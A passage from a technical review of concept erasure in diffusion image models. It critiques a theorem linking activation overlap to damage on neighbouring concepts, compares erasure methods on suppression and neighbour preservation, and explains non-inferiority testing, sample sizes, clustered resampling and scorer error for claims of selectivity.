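The argument depends on its last two steps, and both are doubtful. In step 2, $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, but for the proof it must be a share of all non-target prompts. The study has 65 concepts, including seven neighbours of "horse". Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, they would cover only 7 of the 64 non-target concepts, or 11% of the non-target prompts, not 81%. The assumption is more plausible if the average covers only close neighbours.

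The smoothness assumption doesn't justify step 3, which extends the argument from horse activations to activations near them. If a prompt originally produces a horse with probability $h$, strong erasure requires its activation to move by at least $(h-\varepsilon)/L$. For a donkey prompt that never produces a horse, $h$ is 0, so its activation need not move at all. The proof therefore has to assume that an intervention can't move horse activations without also moving nearby donkey activations.

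Existing erasure methods tend to disturb neighbouring concepts more than unrelated ones. When Wang and colleagues compared six methods for erasing "horse", all six moved the activations for neighbours more than those for unrelated controls. With TRUST, one of the six, the average movement was 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbours and 3.1 for controls. These results cover only those six methods, and a more precise one could still disturb neighbours less.

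### What thirteen methods achieved

The experiments are useful even if the theorem is too strong. Wang and colleagues measure neighbour preservation (NP) as

$$\text{NP} = 100 \times \operatorname*{mean}_{c'} \frac{\text{share of pictures recognised as } c' \text{ after the intervention}}{\text{share recognised as } c' \text{ before}}$$

where $c'$ runs over the target's neighbours. Control preservation (CP) is the same calculation for three unrelated concepts, and DamageGap is CP minus NP. The averages over the five targets for six of the methods are:

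| Method | Target absent when named (%) | Target drawn on indirect prompts (%) | NP | CP | DamageGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 | 13.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 | 27.9 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.2 | 30.3 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 37.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |

SEOT, which changes the prompt's embedding while the model runs, preserves most neighbours, but the target returns on about a quarter of the indirect prompts. STEREO is at the opposite extreme, removing the target more reliably but preserving fewer neighbours. None of the 13 methods averages both above 90% for absence of the target and above 80 for neighbour preservation (NP).

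On erasure and NP, many of these methods are worse than another one in the study. CPE, a fine-tuning method with a term to protect other concepts, removes the named target in 99.6% of pictures and has an NP of 71.9, so it dominates AdvUnlearn, SLD and RECE. It does not dominate STEREO, whose erasure is 0.2 points higher (about one picture in 500) but whose NP is 54 points lower. SLD may still be worth using when users will try indirect prompts, because its rate of 0.5% on those prompts is the lowest of all.

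Each method ran at one strength, mostly the one its paper recommends, and UCE ran without a list of concepts to preserve. The 13 points therefore don't show the best trade-off each method could reach. Testing a range of strengths might bring some methods above both thresholds.

### Does overlap explain the damage?

If overlap causes the damage, targets with a higher $\kappa$ should lose more of their neighbours. The NP scores for STEREO, AdvUnlearn and ESD are:

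| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

The results for STEREO and AdvUnlearn match the prediction exactly. ESD's do not, and its best score is for "dog", the target with the most overlap. But ESD removed only 75% of named dogs, compared with 94.5% of named bears, so unequal suppression may explain much of its pattern. STEREO and AdvUnlearn test the prediction better because each removed at least 93% of every target.

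Their pattern has another possible explanation, related to the dispute over kittens. Many of the neighbours are subtypes of their target, including all five for "dog", four of five for "bear", four of seven for "horse" and one of five for "cat". The neighbours of "castle" are mostly other large buildings, such as "palace" and "cathedral". Ranking the targets by their share of subtypes gives the same order as ranking them by $\kappa$. STEREO's 1.8 for "dog" may therefore largely reflect the removal of particular kinds of dog, which someone who wanted no dogs would have asked for.

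Five extra targets help separate the two explanations, because "snake", "fish", "tree" and "car" have only subtypes as neighbours, with $\kappa$ from 0.37 to 0.83. Averaged over four methods, NP falls from 65.0 for "snake" to 58.8 for "car". The direction fits the theory, but the effect is small. Some of these figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the model keeps 93.9% of its control performance after SalUn erases "butterfly", but gets only 0.9% of all neighbour and control pictures right. Both could be true only if the original model had hardly ever drawn the controls correctly.

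The theorem also concerns activations rather than the pictures users see, and how far an activation moves is a poor guide to which method does more visible damage. Smoothness limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves a little, but it doesn't imply that a large movement causes damage. When "dog" is the target, ESD moves the neighbours' activations by 235 units on average and STEREO moves them by 257, yet ESD keeps 93.5% of those neighbours and STEREO keeps 1.8%. When "castle" is the target, ESD moves them much further than STEREO does (128 units against 76) but still keeps more of them (83.0% against 32.0%).

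### Whether perfect selectivity is possible

Whether an intervention removes only its target depends partly on how the target is defined. Mares are horses, so no model can stop drawing horses and still draw mares. The same conflict affects one of the paper's successes. ESD removes "snake" from 97.9% of pictures, but its NP of 81.3 means the model still draws cobras, pythons and boas, which are snakes.

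For distinct concepts, some interventions come close to removing only the target. SEOT removes "castle" from 98.0% of pictures and keeps 98.2% of its neighbours, though the removal figure comes from only 60 pictures. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD removes 99% of named cats with an NP of 90.9, even though the estimated $\kappa$ for "cat" is 0.65. High overlap therefore doesn't rule out a good result on both measures. Neither result proves that only the target was removed, because no one can check every prompt. NP also counts recognisable neighbours but doesn't measure whether the pictures stayed the same.

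*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies the stricter goal of removing all information about a concept from a model's representations. It derives how much other information can survive, and the conditions for perfect erasure depend on the distribution of the data. Its erasure function requires that distribution, which is hard to estimate from few samples. An image model can stop drawing cats without meeting this standard, because its activations may still contain information about cats that doesn't affect the images.

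Before running an intervention, a tester can use $\kappa$ as a rough warning about which targets need the most near controls. The ranking of targets is fairly stable across layers and denoising steps, but the values vary. For "castle", the estimate is 0.77 at step 10 and 0.27 at step 25, and on SDXL it is 0.72. On Flux, which has a different architecture, the estimate is close to 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot, so it can't predict anything there. ESD still damages neighbours on Flux, keeping only 36% to 41% of them when it removes 78% to 85% of three named targets, while at least 95% of the unrelated controls survive.

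## Choose sample sizes and test a claim of no change

People who recommend an intervention usually want to claim that the controls did not change. The usual evidence is a significance test that finds no difference, but with too few images a test will often miss a real difference. Suppose the original model draws a bicycle in 27 of 30 images and the changed model in 24 of 30. The 10-point drop isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the loss runs from −8 to 28 points. The intervention may have done no harm to bicycles, or it may have removed them from more than a quarter of images.

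*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, reports that around half of scientific papers mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in replication studies. If an original study and its replication are both small enough, their results will nearly always agree in showing no significant effect.

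### Test whether the loss is small enough

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first fixes a margin $m$, the largest loss that would be acceptable. Let $\hat L$ be the measured loss, which is the original model's success rate minus the changed model's, and let SE be its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The test starts from the assumption that the true loss is at least $m$, and the intervention passes only if

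$$\hat L + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

The left side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. In the bicycle example, that limit is 10 + 15 = 25 points, so the intervention fails the test at any sensible margin. With this test, a small sample makes it harder to claim preservation.

An equivalence test covers changes in both directions. It requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between $-m$ and $+m$, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In EMMA, recognition of random other celebrities rose by 11.2 points after MACE erased a celebrity. That result could pass a non-inferiority test, because recognition did not fall, but it would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. A provider usually needs only non-inferiority, while a researcher who claims that a component has no effect on other faces needs equivalence.

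Neither test can show that the change is exactly zero. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to such trials in medicine, points out that this would take an infinite sample. With ordinary significance tests, very large samples make even trivial changes significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore reports the tightest margin that its data support, which readers can compare with the margin they would accept. For a loss, the tightest margin is the left side of the formula above.

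### Choose the margin before the run

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as its original. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number that came from the results.

The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points because its tests could not resolve smaller differences, and it advises a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, adds that researchers who call a difference important when it favours a treatment can't call the same difference trivial in an equivalence trial. Likewise, a paper that presents a 1-point lead in preservation over a rival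 as an advantage can't use a 3-point margin to claim that its own intervention does no harm.

Axelsson also warns about comparing each new treatment with the previous one. If each of five successive versions of an intervention is allowed to lose 2 points relative to the last, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the original model. Each version therefore needs a comparison with the original.

### What 120 images can show

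Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, erased 13 concepts one at a time. For each changed model they used the other 12 as controls and generated 10 images of each, 120 in all. Suppose a model gets 90% of such images right. If the images are independent, the 95% interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{120}} = 0.054$$

or about 5 points either way. That is the uncertainty for one model, and a comparison of two models is less certain still.

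To plan a non-inferiority test, let $p$ be the success rate of both models. The number of independent images per model that gives an 80% chance of passing when there is no true loss is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The 0.842 comes from the 80% chance. With $p = 0.9$ and a margin of 2 points, $n$ is about 2,800. With 120 images per model, the smallest margin the test could reliably meet is nearly 10 points. If the true loss is 1 point, it is only 1 point below the 2-point margin, and the test needs about four times as many images as the 2,800 above.

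Lu and colleagues mainly studied whether the target was really gone, and 120 images are enough to find severe damage. Their average accuracy on controls was 75.0% after UCE and 52.2% after gradient ascent. They give no control score for the original model. The nearest figure is 78.0%, for the original model finishing its own partly denoised images of the erased concepts. If the control baseline is similar, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by about 26 points, which a single set of 120 images could easily detect. The drop of about 3 points after UCE would be too small to detect with that many images.

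Finding no failures is also weak evidence when the sample is small. By the "rule of three", explained in *Missing data as data*, zero failures in $n$ independent trials give a 95% interval from 0 to $3/n$ for the failure rate. With 120 images, the upper end is 2.5%. This applies to suppression too. A target that never appeared in 120 test images could still appear 25,000 times in a million similar prompts. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 images without a failure.

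### Use the same seeds to need fewer images

If both models start from the same prompts and seeds, many of the same images will succeed or fail in both, and only the pairs with different results add uncertainty. Let $p_d$ be the share of such pairs. Singh's formula for paired tests is then

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times p_d}{m^2}$$

Two unrelated sets of images with 90% success would disagree on 18% of pairs, which gives the same number as before. If pairing lowers the disagreement to 6%, the test needs a third as many:

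| Margin (points) | Images per model, unpaired | Images per model, paired, 6% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,100 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 930 |
| 5 | 450 | 150 |
| 10 | 110 | 40 |

Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals, Singh found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of about four. The gain could be smaller for images, because an intervention that rearranges every picture may change which seeds fail. A pilot run with a few hundred pairs can estimate $p_d$.

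The paired results should include both the pairs that broke and the pairs that improved. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired successes and failures, compares the number of pairs that broke with the number that improved. If the two numbers are equal, the test shows no difference, however many pairs changed.

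### Images from one prompt are not independent

All these numbers assume that each image is a separate piece of evidence. But ten images of a French horn share a concept and often a prompt, so if the changed model has trouble with French horns, most of the ten will fail together. If $k$ is the number of images per concept and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, then $n$ images are worth only

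$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 12 concepts, 10 images each and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, the 120 images are worth 32, and the interval grows from 5 points to 10 either way. Generating more images of the same 12 concepts can never raise their worth above 40.

Language-model tests can also understate the standard error by treating related questions as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

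The remedy is to resample whole groups:

1. Compute the loss for each concept, keeping the seed pairs together.
2. Draw as many concepts as there are on the list, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average their losses.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile as the upper limit of the loss.

With only a dozen concepts, this limit tends to be too low, so a tester should use several dozen. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a formula-based non-inferiority test for grouped data. If the claim covers only the concepts on the list, the tester can keep the list fixed and resample the prompts within each concept. To support a claim about concepts in general, the tester must resample the concepts, and the claim still extends only to concepts like those on the list.

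More concepts and prompts are therefore usually a better use of computing time than more seeds. In Miller's worked example, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. George and colleagues use about 60 concepts with 20 prompts each and 8 images per prompt, or nearly 10,000 images per model. If we again assume a correlation of 0.3 within each concept, these images give as much information as about 200 independent ones, six times as much as the smaller design.

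A claim about a method, rather than about one changed model, also needs several training runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) treats each run as one observation, because a larger test set can't reduce the variation between runs. In Singh's experiment, changing the random sample of data used to tune two compression methods reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

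### Report the worst concepts

Suppose two interventions, tested on the same 12 controls, have these losses in percentage points:

| | Mean loss | Median loss | Worst loss | Concepts losing more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 of 12 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 36 | 1 of 12 |

With enough images, both would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 4 points, even though B has ruined one concept. SEE found a similar problem, where erasing "cup" halved the success rate for "wine glass". A plot or table of every concept's loss, sorted from worst to best, shows the difference.

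The worst score can also mislead, because a concept can score low by chance. If 12 concepts all have a true success rate of 90% and the tester generates 10 images of each, there is a 58% chance that at least one concept scores 7 out of 10 or lower. The tester should therefore generate new images of the few lowest-scoring concepts and report the scores from those images.

### Test many concepts at once

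Testing each concept separately produces false alarms. With 100 undamaged controls and a 5% threshold, about five will seem damaged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the concepts it flags. The tester sorts the $J$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{J}\,q$$

and flags the first $k$ concepts. Here $q$ is the chosen rate, often 5%. Suppose ten concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.041 and five above 0.1. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags four concepts. Testing without a correction would flag five.

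Ong and colleagues needed such a correction in their study of steering because they had up to 3,432 pairs of behaviours to test on Gemma-3-4B. About 170 of these would have passed an uncorrected 5% test even if steering had no side effects. They also treated each of the 96 prompts as one observation, so generating 20 responses per prompt did not make the results look more certain than they were. The free software *evalci* (2026) offers this multiple-testing correction, grouped standard errors and sample-size calculations.

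Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to call a concept damaged, which favors a finding of no damage. Preservation therefore needs its own test, even if the procedure flags nothing. To claim that every control survived, the tester can run a non-inferiority test on each one and require all of them to pass. That requirement makes a correction unnecessary, but the tests need many images. With a 90% success rate for both models, unpaired images and a 10-point margin, about 110 images per concept from each model give each test an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 12 pass is then only 7%. Raising it to 80% takes about 250 images per concept from each model.

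### Errors in the scorer

More images reduce chance error, but they do nothing about a classifier that makes mistakes. If the classifier finds the concept in a share $a$ of the images that contain it and in a share $b$ of those that don't, a true loss $L$ appears as

$$L_{\text{observed}} = (a-b)\,L$$

With $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 10%, a true loss of 3 points is measured as 2.4 points. A poor scorer therefore makes it easier to pass a test of no change.

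This formula assumes the classifier is equally accurate on both models' images, which EMMA's hand-labelled check contradicts. Suppose both models draw a bicycle 90% of the time, and the classifier wrongly reports a bicycle in 2% of the other images. If it recognises 97% of the original model's bicycles but only 90% of the changed model's, the scores are 87.5% and 81.2%, an apparent loss of 6.3 points that comes entirely from the classifier.

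Measurement errors can also make suppression look better than it is. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the detector NudeNet labels collapsed, noisy images as safe because they contain no human features. The paper uses a vision-language model to sort images into "not relevant", "safe", "partial" and "full", and doesn't count "not relevant" images as successes. This excludes noise, but it also excludes good images of other subjects, which may be acceptable replacements. Separate labels for "broken" and "different subject" would distinguish these cases.

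The four scorers in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* rank all six interventions in the same order on the preserve set, which supports the ranking. But their scores for UCE range from 64.9% to 67.5%, while their scores for the original model are nearly equal. A loss could therefore be within a 2-point margin with one scorer and exceed it with another.

High agreement can also arise by chance. If two scorers each find a bicycle in 95% of images, they will agree on 90.5% even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

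$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

An observed agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26.

People can check the scorer directly by labeling a random sample of images from each model without knowing which model made them. If 180 of the 200 images labeled for each model show a bicycle, a 90% detection rate for the scorer is uncertain by more than 4 points. A sample of this size can reveal a bad scorer, but it can't support a claim about a 2-point loss. For that, people can label all the pairs on which the scorer gives the two models different results, plus a random sample of the rest.

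The scoring rule must also stay fixed. Singh changed only the rule that extracts a model's answer from its text, and accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the outputs were identical.

### What a selectivity report should contain

Singh proposes five items for any claim that two models are equivalent: a margin, a paired test, the number of changed answers, the required sample size and the individual results. A claim of selectivity needs these and several more:

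| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The target's boundary and the full list of prompts | Readers can't tell whether a missing kitten is a success or a failure |
| The original model's score on every set of prompts | The intervention gets credit for a target that never appeared, or blame for a control that the original model couldn't draw |
| Suppression and preservation at the same strength | An intervention that does almost nothing looks selective |
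| Separate scores for near, unrelated, co-occurring and compositional controls | Easy controls hide damage close to the target |
| Results at several strengths | A weak default setting beats a better method |
| A sham or random intervention, if the claim is about what a component does | General disruption looks like a specific effect |
| The margin, the reason for it and the date it was fixed | The tester picks a margin that the results happen to meet |
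| The upper limit of the loss and the sample size required | A test too small to find damage counts as evidence of none |
| The numbers of concepts, prompts, seeds and training runs, and the unit of resampling | Repeated images make the result look too certain |
| The number of pairs that broke and the number that improved | Gains cancel losses |
| The loss for every concept, with new images of the worst ones | An average hides a ruined concept, or bad luck looks like ruin |
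| The number of tests and the correction used | Chance findings look like side effects |
| The scorer's error rate on both models' images, from blind human labels | The scorer's mistakes look like damage or hide it |
| The images, seeds and individual scores | Nobody else can check the claim or apply a different margin |
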